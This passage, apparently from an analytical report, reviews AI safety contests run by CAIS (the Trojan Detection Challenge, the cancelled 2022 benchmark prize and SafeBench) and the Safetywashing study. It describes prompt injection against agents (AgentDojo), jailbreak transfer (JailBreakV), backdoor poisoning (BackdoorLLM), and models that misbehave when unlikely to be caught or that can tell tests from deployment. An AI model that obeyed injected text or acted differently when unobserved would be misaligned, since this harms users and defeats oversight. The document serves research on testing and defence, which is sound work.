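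This makes the track harder to classify than its predecessor. An unintended trigger, like an ordinary adversarial attack, exploits a weakness that nobody planted. Part of the score therefore measured something close to adversarial robustness, though the organisers called the whole task Trojan detection.

The red-teaming track was closer still. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone malicious does. The organisers supplied a language model they had trained to avoid certain harmful behaviours, and entrants submitted inputs meant to trigger them. Automatic classifiers judged whether each input worked, and the leaderboard showed the results as percentages. There was no chance level like the 50% in Trojan detection, and an input that failed scored nothing.

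The ten teams with the best automatic scores advanced to a manual evaluation of their entries. Mazeika (2023), in *TDC 2023 Update*, confirmed that the manual scores decided the final order. Manual scoring presumably made it harder to win by fooling the classifier without getting the model to do anything harmful.

The track gave prizes for successful attacks, not for making the model harder to attack. The workshop count above treated papers on attacks as robustness research, so by that standard this track also belongs under adversarial robustness. Its organisers instead described the whole contest in terms of monitoring, and NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) gives its aim as detecting "hidden functionality".

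Some of the people involved also went on to study defence. The contest's profile on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023*, lists HarmBench among a team member's papers. HarmBench is a framework for evaluating automated red teaming and how reliably models refuse harmful requests. The track had set a similar problem a few months earlier, so the experience very likely contributed to HarmBench, although the shared personnel don't prove that HarmBench grew directly out of the track.

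The 2023 prizes probably totalled $30,000, compared with $50,000 in 2022. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) lists the $30,000 under the red-teaming track, but CodaLab had listed the full $50,000 next to every track of the 2022 contest. How the organisers divided the $30,000 between Trojans and red teaming isn't known.

### The purses by category

The table gives the advertised prize money for the four contests, which may be much more than the organisers paid out.

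| Category | Contest | Advertised purse |
|---|---|---:|
| Robustness only | None | $0 |
| Monitoring | Trojan Detection Challenge 2022 | $50,000 |
| Monitoring and adversarial robustness | Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 | $30,000 |
| Monitoring or alignment | Moral uncertainty | $100,000 |
| Systemic safety | Autocast | $625,000 |
| **Total** | | **$805,000** |

If half of the $30,000 in 2023 prize money was for red teaming, adversarial robustness accounted for $15,000, or about 2% of the total. Even the full $30,000 would be less than 4%. Without the $500,000 of Autocast money that CAIS hadn't promised to cover, those shares would be about 5% and 10%. There was no contest for long-tail robustness. Some Autocast questions involved predicting rare events, but nobody tested whether a system kept working during one.

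Systemic safety had more than three-quarters of the contests' advertised money. This is almost the reverse of the workshop, where it had few papers. The organisers' choice of topics greatly affected what the contests offered to pay for, but the uncertainty over Autocast makes it hard to say how much research resulted.

### Why was there no robustness contest?

One possible reason is that robustness researchers already had prizes and leaderboards. In 2021, the company RealAI funded best-paper awards at an adversarial robustness workshop hosted by the computer vision conference ICCV (ICCV, 2021). The following year, the Robust Vision Challenge ranked methods by their performance across several datasets. Its rewards included a talk and an invitation to publish, according to the University of Stuttgart's *VIS(US) Members at ECCV 2022* (2022). However, there is no evidence that CAIS avoided robustness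 because of such prizes. The Trojan Detection Challenge also counts against this explanation, because its organisers went ahead despite knowing about TrojAI.

A preference for neglected problems is a better-supported explanation for the choice of contests. Hendrycks had given adversarial robustness low scores for neglectedness, which was a reason to spend prize money elsewhere. But the contest announcements don't give this reason. The Trojan organisers stressed the open question of whether attackers or defenders had the advantage, and the newsletter stressed the value of forecasting to policymakers.

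The clearest evidence for the preference is a robustness prize that CAIS isn't known to have run. The AROW workshop (2022), held at ECCV, another computer vision conference, offered three best-paper awards of $10,000 each. To qualify, papers had to study something other than small pixel changes, such as adversarially chosen snow, visible patches or attacks whose form the defender doesn't know in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues had asked for the same kinds of work in 2021. The FTX Future Fund, which paid for the awards, wanted papers more relevant to long-term threats than the usual adversarial robustness research. So a funder close to these contests was willing to pay for robustness research as long as it avoided the crowded part of the field.

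The AROW prize is also some evidence that sponsors were interested in robustness and didn't steer CAIS away from it. The Future Fund gave more than 100 outside people, called regrantors, their own budgets and let them recommend projects. Its staff screened the recommendations mainly for possible harms, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually decided within 72 hours. A regrantor may have suggested the Trojan contest, but the fund's staff probably didn't choose its subject.

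Autocast's organisers had picked the topic and opened the contest months before they knew whether Open Philanthropy would pay. They expected that it might want to turn the contest into a NeurIPS 2023 competition to encourage work on forecasting models. Open Philanthropy could therefore have changed the contest's format or left most of the prizes unfunded, but it doesn't seem to have chosen forecasting over robustness.

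## How were the benchmark prizes designed, and why was the first one cancelled?

In the Trojan Detection Challenge, entrants built methods to pass a test written by the organisers. CAIS also announced two competitions in which entrants would write the test themselves. The first, in October 2022, offered up to $500,000 for safety benchmark ideas, but CAIS cancelled it. The second, SafeBench, opened in March 2024 and awarded $250,000.

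### Why pay for tests instead of methods?

A prize for a benchmark can influence much more research than it pays for, because a popular benchmark gives other researchers a score to improve, and their own funders mostly pay for that work. By comparison, someone who invents a new defence for image classifiers may get a paper or two out of it.

Hendrycks makes a similar argument in CAIS's *Devising ML Metrics*, an essay that Thomas Woodside helped draft in 2022. In his view, anyone who wants to popularise a new subfield has to find a metric that tracks progress in it, then turn that metric into a benchmark. He recommends a test set large enough to detect a 1% improvement, usually a few thousand examples. Current systems should score badly on the benchmark, because researchers who see a score of 90% will assume there's little left to do. He also wants a single overall number, since people won't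 remember or report eight.

Hendrycks doesn't expect most attempts to create a benchmark to succeed. Researchers may ignore a benchmark that is expensive or awkward to run, however important its subject is. They also prefer benchmarks that other people already use, so only a few become very influential. Some of the money spent on benchmarks will therefore probably have no effect on the field.

Some of this advice is hard to follow in adversarial robustness. Hendrycks wants scores to stay comparable over time without updates to the benchmark, but a fixed set of attacks soon stops being a useful test, as with the doctored stop signs. He suggests including many types of attack, which helps. He adds that a program generating endless variations of one attack provides much less variety than it seems to.

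### The 2022 offer

CAIS's *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas* offered $50,000 to $100,000 for each winning idea. CAIS guaranteed at least $100,000 in total and would spend up to $500,000 if the entries were good enough. Entrants had until August 2023 to submit a short write-up explaining how their benchmark would work, and didn't need a dataset or code. The judges were Hendrycks and two alignment researchers, Paul Christiano and Collin Burns.

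CAIS wanted benchmarks that would encourage research on reducing existential risk. It listed the four categories, calling the fourth "safety applications", and referred entrants to *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* for example research directions.

Those examples gave little help to anyone interested in long-tail robustness. The contest's definition of robustness covered both adversaries and highly unusual situations, so an idea about hailstorms and broken traffic lights would have met it. But "Open Problems in AI X-Risk" lists only adversarial robustness under that heading, compared with four topics under alignment and at least four under monitoring. The post's goal for robustness is a system that makes reliable decisions even when an attacker has a large budget and uses a method nobody expected. An entrant could turn that goal into a benchmark fairly directly, using the test on unseen attacks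 that Hendrycks proposes in his talk.

One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum liked the size of the prizes because earlier, smaller ones hadn't attracted much work from outside the community. The contest was cancelled before anyone could find out whether larger prizes would.

### What happened to the money

The FTX Future Fund supported the contest through its regranting programme. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, about two weeks after CAIS announced the prizes. The American Bankruptcy Institute (2023), citing Reuters, reports that the fund's staff resigned the same day and warned that the fund was unlikely to honour its grants. Nick Beckstead, who had worked at the fund, wrote that it was also very unlikely to pay its own prizes for work on the future of AI.

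CAIS may not have cancelled the benchmark contest immediately. When a LessWrong reader asked whether the FTX situation would end it, someone replied, "It hasn't been canceled." Other readers reported that the contest's website had stopped working.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, one person confirmed the cancellation and thought the funding had been cut. This person had not been involved in the decision and suggested asking Oliver Z, who then said the competition lost its funding because FTX collapsed. Oliver Z was probably speaking as a member of CAIS's staff, since he also posted job advertisements for CAIS that refer to "our mission".

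The evidence for the link to FTX therefore goes beyond the dates, but it still depends on one short forum comment. CAIS doesn't seem to have published a formal notice with a date or an explanation. It isn't known whether CAIS had received part of the grant or looked for another sponsor. CAIS had told Autocast's entrants that it would cover a $125,000 round if necessary, so it evidently had some money for prizes. It is unclear why it didn't continue the benchmark contest on a smaller scale.

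Nothing suggests that the categories had anything to do with the cancellation. The funding would have disappeared whatever subject CAIS had chosen.

### A second attempt with a different sponsor

CAIS found a new sponsor in Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt. The contest was called "SafeBench", a name that a commenter on *Race to the Top*, a forum post about safety benchmarks, had already used for the $500,000 version. The table compares the two calls.

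| | 2022 contest | SafeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | FTX Future Fund regranting | Schmidt Sciences |
| Entry period | October 2022 to August 2023 (planned) | 25 March 2024 to 25 February 2025 |
| Total prizes | $100,000 to $500,000 | $250,000 |
| Individual prizes | $50,000 to $100,000 | Three of $50,000 and five of $20,000 |
| Minimum entry | Short write-up of an idea | Paper, or detailed write-up with source code |
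| Stated aim | Reduce existential risk from AI | Assess and reduce risks from AI |
| Judges | Hendrycks, Christiano, Burns | Hendrycks, Zico Kolter, Bo Li, Mark Greaves |

The definition of robustness is word for word the same in both calls and almost identical to the one on the NeurIPS workshop's official page. CAIS changed other definitions. In 2022, monitoring meant discovering unintended functions in a model, and CAIS's SafeBench announcement added detecting malicious use and monitoring predictions. CAIS also removed the two examples, cybersecurity and forecasting, from the definition of safety applications. The SafeBench announcement didn't include example ideas or refer entrants to "Open Problems in AI X-Risk", so it gave robustness researchers even less direction than the 2022 call had.

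CAIS didn't reserve prizes for any category in either contest. SafeBench's eight prizes differed only in size, so the judges could have given all of them to robustness benchmarks, or none. SafeBench received nearly 100 submissions, according to CAIS's newsletter *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring* (2025), which also announced the winners. Robustness was the most popular category among them, according to CAIS's page on the winners.

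SafeBench's eligibility rules make it harder to tell what effect the prize money had. Benchmarks released before 25 March 2024 couldn't win, but later ones could, and teams could enter papers they had already written. A team that was nearly finished when SafeBench opened could have won $50,000 without changing its plans. The 2022 contest, by contrast, could have paid for ideas that nobody would otherwise have proposed, but some of them might never have become working benchmarks.

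Schmidt Sciences' *SAFE AI Research Agenda* (2024) said that the scientific basis for safety benchmarks was rarely clear and that improved models were quickly surpassing them. The sponsor therefore had a reason to want better benchmarks in any category.

### When is progress on a benchmark beneficial?

*Challenges or prizes related to top problems*, an online list of contests, gives six criteria for SafeBench entries:

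- They clearly assess the safety of AI systems.
- Progress on them would be beneficial.
- They are fine-grained.
- They are easy to evaluate.
- They have an appropriate difficulty.
- They include code.

CAIS later named the first, second and fourth of these when it described how the judges chose the winners. The original announcement also required benchmarks to "clearly delineate safety and capabilities", so that the contest would encourage safety but not general advances in AI.

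The criterion about beneficial progress is easy to apply to a test of defences, because a higher score means the model resists more attacks, which most people would call an improvement. It is much harder to apply to a dangerous-capability evaluation, where a higher score means the model is more capable of doing something harmful, such as breaking into a website.

A test of a dangerous skill can be made to fit in at least two ways. The designers can reverse the scoring, so that progress means removing the skill. Or the judges can count the warning as the benefit, since a company needs to know what its model can do before releasing it. CAIS doesn't seem to have explained which interpretation its judges used, but some of the winners test hacking skills, so the judges can't have required higher scores to be good in every case.

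A benchmark can also meet this criterion but fail the one about capabilities. Suppose it consists of photographs of rare road conditions. Models that score better would probably make self-driving cars safer, but a developer might achieve those scores without any safety research, just by training larger vision models.

### Measuring the overlap with capabilities

In July 2024, while SafeBench was open, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how often this happens. The title is the paper's term for presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. Nine of the twelve authors, including Hendrycks, were affiliated with CAIS.

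They first gave each language model a capabilities score. They collected results for $m$ models on $b$ ordinary benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and common sense, and put them in a table $B$ with a row for each model. After putting the benchmarks on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of results that varied most between models. Calling those weights $PC_1$, the score for model $i$ is

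$\text{capabilities score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$

This number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the 26 chat models in the study. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models twice, once by capabilities score and once by their results on a safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the two orders are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. They arranged the scores on every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer.

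On average, two ordinary capability benchmarks had a correlation of 67.5%. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. They also calculated correlations with the computing power used in training and got similar results.

For vision models, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, took the place of the capabilities score. The robustness results were as follows:

| Robustness benchmark | What the model faces | Correlation with capabilities |
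|---|---|---:|
| ANLI | Questions that people wrote to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Typos, paraphrases and other edits to standard questions | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Stronger versions of some of those edits | 45.8% |
| Human jailbreaks | Prompts that people wrote to get past a chatbot's refusals | −31.4% |
| TAP | Jailbreak prompts written by another language model | −42.8% |
| GCG | Strings of text found by automated search | −28.4% |
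| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that vision models find difficult | 97.9% |
| PGD | Small pixel changes found by automated search | −41.8% |

The AdvGLUE result is especially bad because the standard questions it is based on had a 61.7% correlation with general ability even before they were edited. The attacks therefore did nothing to separate robustness from general ability. They were designed to fool BERT and RoBERTa, two much older language models, and newer models may be capable enough that the edits don't affect them.

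PGD approximates the attacker's search in the adversarial training formula given earlier. The test used 63 adversarially trained networks, and the more accurate ones tended to be less robust to the attack. This fits the complaint that known defences reduce accuracy.

Ren and colleagues discuss ImageNet-A under adversarial robustness, but in the 2021 paper's terms it is closer to long-tail robustness, because nobody altered its photographs to attack a model. If other long-tail benchmarks behave like ImageNet-A, a judge who wants to separate safety from capabilities will tend to prefer benchmarks of jailbreaks to benchmarks of strange road scenes. More money would then go to adversarial robustness, even if nobody had decided to neglect long tails. However, one benchmark is weak evidence for a general pattern.

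Results in other areas were equally mixed. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of how well chatbots satisfy users, had a 78.7% correlation with capabilities, and scores on ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, had an 82.2% correlation. Sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer, got worse in more capable models (−66.8%). On WMDP, which tests knowledge useful for building weapons or hacking, the correlations were negative because its scoring is reversed, and ranged from −81.1% to −87.5%. Overall, about half of the safety benchmarks overlapped heavily with capabilities. The study didn't cover Trojans or anomaly detection, which lacked well-established benchmarks, so it provides little evidence about much of monitoring.

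Calibration shows how a small change in scoring can remove the overlap. The Brier score, a common measure of how good a model's probabilities are, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy on language tasks. If $c$ is the model's confidence in an answer and $p_c$ is how often it's right at that level of confidence, the score has two parts:

$\mathbb{E}[(p_c - c)^2] + \mathbb{E}[p_c(1 - p_c)]$

The first part of the Brier score is calibration error, and the second mostly falls as accuracy rises. For example, a model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and about 0.05 (lower is better). Using the square root of the calibration error alone reduced the correlation to 20.1%.

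Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capabilities. SafeBench's published criteria, which predate the paper, don't include this. The paper also suggests a reason for funders to check the correlation, since researchers can describe ordinary capabilities work as safety to appeal to grantmakers. In a contest with four broad categories, they could do this under any of the four.

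### How far to trust the correlations

A safety property still matters even if it improves with capability. If larger models make fewer dangerous mistakes on the road, pedestrians are safer. Ren and colleagues accept that a benchmark may measure something desirable even when its scores correlate highly with capability, but they argue that researchers should spend their time on problems that larger models won't solve anyway. This argument is about neglectedness, and it depends on a forecast that current trends will continue.

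Researchers can also avoid much of the problem by comparing defences on the same model, so that differences in general capability don't affect the result. Ren and colleagues reply that norms like this one tend to erode. Early research on image corruption, such as blur or snow, used scores that controlled for capability, but later work moved towards scores that didn't.

The sample is also small, at 26 models. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −60% to 10% for the GCG correlation and 10% to 70% for AdvGLUE++. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because many of the models come from the same few companies. The data support a distinction between ANLI and GCG, but they aren't precise enough to determine whether the AdvGLUE++ correlation is above or below the 40% line.

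The explanation for the jailbreak results is also uncertain. Ren and colleagues suggest that fixed sets of attacks are more prone to safetywashing than attacks that adapt to the model. But their three jailbreak tests used prompts prepared in advance on other models, so they didn't adapt either. The low correlations may instead reflect how much effort each company put into training its chatbot to refuse. A weak model may also pass some of these tests because it can't do the harmful task.

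CAIS had an interest in the results because it had spent years promoting some of these research areas and criticising others. However, the benchmarks with high correlations include ETHICS and ImageNet-A, which Hendrycks had helped to create. He had also anticipated part of the robustness result in his 2022 post, where he wrote that automated attacks on text models did little for general capabilities, whereas examples written by people seemed to improve them. This supports the findings but weakens the paper's repeated claim that only measurement can settle such questions.

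Later research casts doubt on the jailbreak tests for a different reason. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, identify problems at every stage of these tests: choosing the harmful requests, searching for attacks, generating the model's answers and using another language model to judge them. They argue that small datasets and inconsistent methods sometimes make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly. Random error pulls correlations towards zero, so a jailbreak benchmark could look independent of capabilities partly because it measures robustness poorly.

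*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu et al., 2026) reviews the field and provides a roadmap for improving safety benchmarks and a checklist for their designers. Designers have to decide how much detail a score should keep. If a benchmark only counts failures, an AI agent that reveals a user's phone number scores as badly as one that empties the user's bank account. The single overall number that Hendrycks recommends makes a benchmark easier to adopt, but it can hide differences like this.

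## What did the SafeBench winners measure, and how much of the money went to robustness?

In April 2025, the Center for AI Safety announced that eight benchmarks had won SafeBench prizes, from nearly 100 entries. It said the judges valued the three first-prize winners for their usefulness in evaluating the most advanced models, their relevance to current safety problems and their large, broad datasets.

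| Benchmark | Prize | What it tests |
|---|---:|---|
| Cybench | $50,000 | Solving professional-level hacking puzzles |
| AgentDojo | $50,000 | Whether AI agents keep working properly when the data they read contain hostile instructions |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | Trojans in language models, and defences against them |
| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | Exploiting known flaws in web applications |
| JailBreakV | $20,000 | Whether models that accept images still refuse harmful requests under attack |
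| Poser | $20,000 | Telling a well-behaved model from one that misbehaves when it is unlikely to be caught |
| Situational Awareness Dataset | $20,000 | What a model knows about itself and its circumstances |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Finding and correcting mistakes in biology lab protocols |

All eight winning benchmarks are about language models or systems built on them, and none is about small pixel changes to images, the usual subject of robustness research in 2021.

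### AgentDojo

AgentDojo is the clearest example of a robustness benchmark among the winners. It tests AI agents, here meaning language models connected to tools such as an email inbox or a bank account. An agent has to read messages and web pages from strangers, but a language model has no formal way to separate instructions from data. Prompt injection, the subject of Perez and Ribeiro's 2022 workshop paper, exploits this weakness.

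*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank, all filled with invented data. It includes 97 tasks for a user to give an AI agent and 27 goals for an attacker. One user task is to pay a bill stored in a text file, and one attacker goal is to make the agent send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The user tasks take up to 18 tool calls.

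Each security test case combines a user's task with an attacker's goal from the same setting. The workspace has 40 tasks and 6 goals, Slack has 21 and 5, travel has 20 and 7, and banking has 16 and 9, which gives

$40 \times 6 + 21 \times 5 + 20 \times 7 + 16 \times 9 = 629$

The hostile text appears where an outsider could realistically put it, such as in an email. After each run, a program checks the simulated accounts and the agent's answer to see whether the agent did its task and the attacker succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to have another language model judge the results, because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

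They report three numbers:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- **Targeted attack success rate** is the share of security cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

A security score alone would be misleading, because an agent that never opened an email would resist every injection in the inbox but be of little use. This makes Hendrycks's advice to give a benchmark one overall number hard to follow here.

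The first results, from 2024, cover ten models and one generic attack:

| Model | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.4% | 54.1% | 28.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 53.1% | 33.2% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.6% | 28.9% | 25.6% |
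| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.1% | 34.2% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.5% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.9% | 34.7% | 8.4% |
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |

Command R+ was the hardest model to hijack and also the least useful. Debenedetti and colleagues explain that a weak model often fails to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection has worked. They call the overall pattern, in which better models are easier to attack, a form of inverse scaling. They note that the Inverse Scaling Prize, one of the contests in the 2022 newsletter, had produced a similar observation.

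The table also allows a rough version of the test from *Safetywashing*. Across the ten models, benign utility and attack success have a Spearman correlation of about 79%, so a developer couldn't expect to improve resistance to this attack just by making a model more capable. Utility under attack has a correlation of about 71% with benign utility, so it mostly reflects how good the agent is at its job. Ten models are a small sample, and benign utility isn't the same as the capabilities score used in *Safetywashing*, but the two security measures clearly differ in how they relate to benign utility.

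Claude 3 Opus is an exception to the pattern. It was almost as useful as GPT-4o, but the attack succeeded about a quarter as often, so a capable model isn't necessarily easy to attack. Comparing models of similar usefulness gives a better idea of their robustness than comparing GPT-4o with Command R+.

GPT-4o's results also varied a lot between settings. Attacks in the Slack setting succeeded 92% of the time, possibly because the attacker controlled much of the text that the agent's tools returned. One of the attacker's goals in the travel setting was never achieved, because it required the agent to book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal information, and the agent often did only one.

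Debenedetti and colleagues then added defences to GPT-4o. Repeating the user's request after every tool call raised benign utility to 85.5%, but the attack still succeeded 27.8% of the time. A separate detector for hostile text raised so many false alarms that utility under attack fell to 21.1%. The best defence against the attack lowered its success rate to 7.5% by making the agent choose its tools before it read any untrusted data. For instance, an agent that has picked only a tool for reading email can't send any. This defence doesn't help if the user's own task requires the tools the attacker needs, as it does in 17% of the test cases, or if the agent can't plan its tools in advance.

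AgentDojo partly avoids the problem with fixed collections of attacks because researchers can add new tasks, defences and attacks, including attacks designed to beat a particular defence. But scores from different versions may not be comparable. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes AgentDojo as having over 900 combinations of tasks and attacks, compared with the original 629. AgentDojo is also cheap to use. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that running all 629 cases on GPT-4o cost about $35.

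### JailBreakV

*JailBreakV* tests how well models that accept images resist jailbreaks, the prompts that get past a model's refusals. Developers usually build such a model around an existing language model. Most earlier research on attacking these models had concentrated on the images. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead asked whether text that jailbreaks an ordinary language model still works on one that also accepts images.

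JailBreakV collected 2,000 harmful requests covering 16 types of forbidden content and used known methods to turn them into 89,940 jailbreak prompts. It tested these on eight language models and kept the 5,000 that worked on the most models. Pairing each prompt with four different pictures produced 20,000 test cases. Another 8,000 cases use attacks in which the image itself carries or supports the harmful request.

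Luo and colleagues ran the benchmark on ten open models. They used Llama Guard, a language model trained to detect harmful content, to determine whether each attack had succeeded. The averages below come from the paper's results for individual models.

| Input | Average attack success |
|---|---:|
| Text jailbreak with a blank image | 57.3% |
| Text jailbreak with random noise | 56.8% |
| Text jailbreak with an ordinary photograph | 54.3% |
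| Text jailbreak with a generated picture on the same topic | 57.6% |
| Image-based attacks | 13.1% |

The choice of picture made little difference to how well the text jailbreaks worked. A developer who protected only the image input would leave the larger weakness in place.

The paper gives 50.5% as the average for the transferred text attacks, but its results for the ten models average 56.5%. The higher figure also fits the paper's average of 44% for the whole benchmark, so 50.5% is probably a mistake. The breakdown by type of forbidden content also appears to contain a mistake, because two models, OmniLMM-12B and Bunny-v1, have identical results for all 16 types. Those results can't be right for OmniLMM, since none is above 51.4% and its overall rate is 58.1%. This affects the paper's finding that the models were most vulnerable to requests about malware and economic harm, though it may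 not overturn it.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the combined models inherit weaknesses from the language models inside them. On those language models alone, the text attacks succeeded 68.7% of the time on average. LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B both use the language model Vicuna-7B, on which the attacks succeeded 92.7% of the time, but the average was about 61% for LLaVA and only 29% for InstructBLIP. The way developers add images to a language model, or train it afterwards, evidently matters a lot too.

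The comparison between text and image attacks is also less fair than it looks. Luo and colleagues picked the 5,000 most effective text prompts from almost 90,000, but describe no similar selection for the image attacks. So the results show that strong text jailbreaks transfer well, but not that a typical text jailbreak is four times as effective as a typical image attack. The researchers also used Llama Guard both to select the prompts and to score the final results. A prompt that tends to produce answers Llama Guard wrongly classifies as harmful is therefore more likely to get into the benchmark and then to count as a success.

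Unlike AgentDojo, JailBreakV has a fixed set of attacks and doesn't measure whether a model remains useful, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

### BackdoorLLM

Entrants in the Trojan contests of 2022 and 2023 had to find hidden behaviour. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) mainly measures how well different methods of planting such behaviour work in language models. It reports more than 200 experiments, covering eight attacks and six models. Some attacks poison the training examples, and others edit the model's weights, interfere with its internal activity or insert misleading steps into its reasoning.

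For the poisoning attacks, the attacker trains the model on a mixture of normal examples and examples containing a trigger. If $\theta$ is the model's weights, the attacker looks for

$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[ L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \lambda L_{\text{backdoor}}(\theta) \right]$

The first term is small when the model answers normal prompts well, and the second is small when the model gives the attacker's chosen answer to prompts with the trigger. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to the hidden behaviour. An attacker needs the first term because a model that behaved badly all the time would be easy to spot.

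Li and colleagues measured how often the unwanted behaviour occurred with the trigger and without it. In one scenario, the trigger was supposed to make the model comply with harmful requests. Across five poisoning attacks on Llama-2-13B-Chat, the average success rate was 10% without the trigger and 90% with it. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the averages were 58% and 89%.

The Trojan made little difference to how often Mistral complied with harmful requests. With the trigger, Mistral's compliance rate was about as high as Llama's, but mostly because Mistral rarely refused anything. The original model, with no Trojan, already complied with about 84% of the harmful requests. In another scenario, the Trojans were meant to make the model refuse harmless requests when the trigger was present. Mistral almost never refused these without the trigger but refused between 58% and 96% of them with it, which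 is much clearer evidence that the Trojans worked.

Larger models were more resistant to edits to their weights, but models that were better at reasoning were more vulnerable to misleading reasoning steps. Li and colleagues also tested seven defences and found them largely ineffective, particularly against Trojans designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from the US government's Trojan programme, describes BackdoorLLM as one of the first benchmarks for Trojans in language models.

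This benchmark would belong under monitoring according to both the 2021 paper's treatment of Trojans and SafeBench's definition of the category. Yet most of the published results report how often attacks succeed, the usual measure in adversarial robustness research. At least one of the eight attacks also needs no access to the training data or weights. It plants misleading reasoning in the prompt while the model is in use, so the model contains nothing for a defender to find beforehand. Either category is reasonable, but the choice matters more here than it did for the workshop's one paper on backdoors, because this benchmark won $50,000.

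### The other five winners

Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, which are security puzzles in which a player finds hidden text by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system or decoding something. The tasks cover subjects such as cryptography, forensics and web security, and subtasks show how far a model got. Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize* reports that a fellow at the university's RegLab created Cybench with a team of computer science students.

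CVE-Bench uses 40 real critical vulnerabilities from a US government database, rather than puzzles. An AI agent tries to exploit them on web applications in an isolated environment.

BioLP-bench tests whether a model can find and correct mistakes in instructions for common laboratory procedures. The same skill could help a legitimate biologist or someone trying to make a biological weapon, so CAIS considers it relevant to safe deployment.

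Poser contains 324 pairs of language models. One model in each pair consistently behaves well, and the other misbehaves when it is unlikely to be caught. Researchers have to tell them apart using only the models' internals. The task resembles the original Trojan Detection Challenge, except that the trigger is a low chance of being caught instead of a patch or a phrase.

The Situational Awareness Dataset has more than 13,000 questions. Some test whether a model can recognise its own writing or predict its own behaviour. Others test whether it can tell if a prompt comes from an internal test or from real use. A model that could reliably tell the difference might behave well only during tests. This possibility had made Hendrycks interested in Trojans.

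### Dividing the $250,000

CAIS didn't publish a category for each winner, so the classification below follows the definitions in the 2021 paper and the SafeBench call, with a separate group for dangerous-capability evaluations.

| Group | Winners | Prize money | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Adversarial robustness | AgentDojo, JailBreakV | $70,000 | 28% |
| Long-tail robustness | None | $0 | 0% |
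| Monitoring or adversarial robustness | BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | 20% |
| Monitoring or alignment | Poser, Situational Awareness Dataset | $40,000 | 16% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Cybench, CVE-Bench, BioLP-bench | $90,000 | 36% |

Robustness got 28% of the money, or 48% if BackdoorLLM is counted. Even the lower figure is far above its share of the contests in 2022 and 2023. JailBreakV's place in the robustness category is less certain than AgentDojo's. Its title refers to robustness, but the paper also describes the failures it finds as weaknesses in alignment, since developers train models to refuse harmful requests to align them with human values. Moving JailBreakV to alignment would leave robustness with AgentDojo's $50,000, or 20%.

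Two of the eight winners (25%) were about robustness, or three (38%) if BackdoorLLM is included. This range is smaller than the one for prize money because BackdoorLLM, the most doubtful case, won one of the largest prizes.

The dangerous-capability evaluations fit the four categories poorly. Unlike AgentDojo, which measures whether a model resists an attacker, Cybench measures how good an attacker the model would be. The 2021 paper included cybersecurity under systemic safety, but its examples were about defence. A high Cybench score might mean that a model would be useful for defence, but it would be equally good evidence of the harm the model could do.

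Monitoring is probably a better fit, because Hendrycks and colleagues had included the unexpected abilities of large models in that category, and a company that runs CVE-Bench before a release is looking for abilities it may not have known about. With all three capability tests and BackdoorLLM, monitoring would account for at least $140,000, or 56% of the money. Counting Poser and the Situational Awareness Dataset as monitoring too would raise its share to 72%.

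These three benchmarks are also hard to reconcile with the rule that entries must clearly separate safety from capabilities, because their scores measure capability. Without them, robustness has 44% of the remaining $160,000, or 75% with BackdoorLLM included. Robustness's share therefore depends on whether capability tests count as safety research and whether Trojan research counts as robustness.

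The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) gave one clue to how it classified the winners, writing that all four categories were well represented among them. The capability tests are the only obvious candidates for safety applications, and Poser and the Situational Awareness Dataset are the most likely candidates for alignment. That would leave BackdoorLLM for monitoring and give robustness 28% of the prize money. But some other classifications would also put a winner in every category, and "well represented" is a vague phrase from a page thanking entrants.

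Robustness received the most entries of any category, but CAIS didn't say how many, so it's impossible to tell whether the judges favoured robustness benchmarks or were harder on them.

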